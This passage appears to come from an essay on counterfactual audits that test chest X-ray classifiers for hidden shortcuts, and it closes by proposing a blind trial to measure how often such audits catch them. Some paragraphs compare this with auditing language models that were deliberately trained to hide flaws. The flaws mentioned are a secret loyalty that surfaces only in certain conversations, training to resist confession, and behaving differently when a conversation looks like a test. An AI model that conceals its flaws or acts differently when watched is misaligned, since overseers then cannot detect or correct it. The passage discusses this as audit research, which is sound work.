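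The best tool's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its flaw. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Similarly, an audit that finds shortcuts planted in scans one way may miss shortcuts planted another way.

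The basic design carries over well from scans to language models. An auditor can change the input, compare the result with a control, and test the whole procedure on models with known flaws. Naming the feature to change is harder in a language model. A radiologist can check whether an edit removed a chest drain, but a secret loyalty may appear only in certain conversations, and the auditor doesn't know which, so most of the work becomes finding the right input.

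Language models may also behave differently when a conversation contains clues that it is a test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning because more capable models might hide their flaws. An ordinary image classifier has no motive to hide a flaw, but retraining it on edited scans can accidentally have a similar effect if it learns to ignore a shortcut only in images with the generator's traces.

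### When to rely on an audit

These audits are most reliable when a classifier fails them. In Pérez-García and colleagues' COVID-19 test, for example, the gap between the biased classifier and its control was far too large for flawed edits to explain. The developer also learns from such a result roughly where to look for the cause, and anyone with the edited images can repeat the test on the next version. A failure like this is reason enough to keep a classifier out of use until someone has explained it.

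The available detection rates for counterfactual audits come mostly from shortcuts that the method's own developers planted, often in small samples and often outside medicine. These rates are a poor guide to whether an audit would catch an unfamiliar shortcut at a new hospital. A hospital told that a classifier "passed a shortcut audit" may also assume that the audit covered features nobody tested. A clean report should therefore list the features tested, the source of the scans, and the detection rate on stand-in classifiers with the same shortcut planted. Without that rate, a clean result is weak evidence even about the features tested.

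A blind trial would improve these estimates more than another image generator would. One team would train 40 chest X-ray classifiers and plant realistic shortcuts in half of them. A second team would audit all 40 without knowing which ones had shortcuts or what the shortcuts were. If the second team caught 18 of the 20 faulty classifiers, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would still be wide, at about 68% to 99%.
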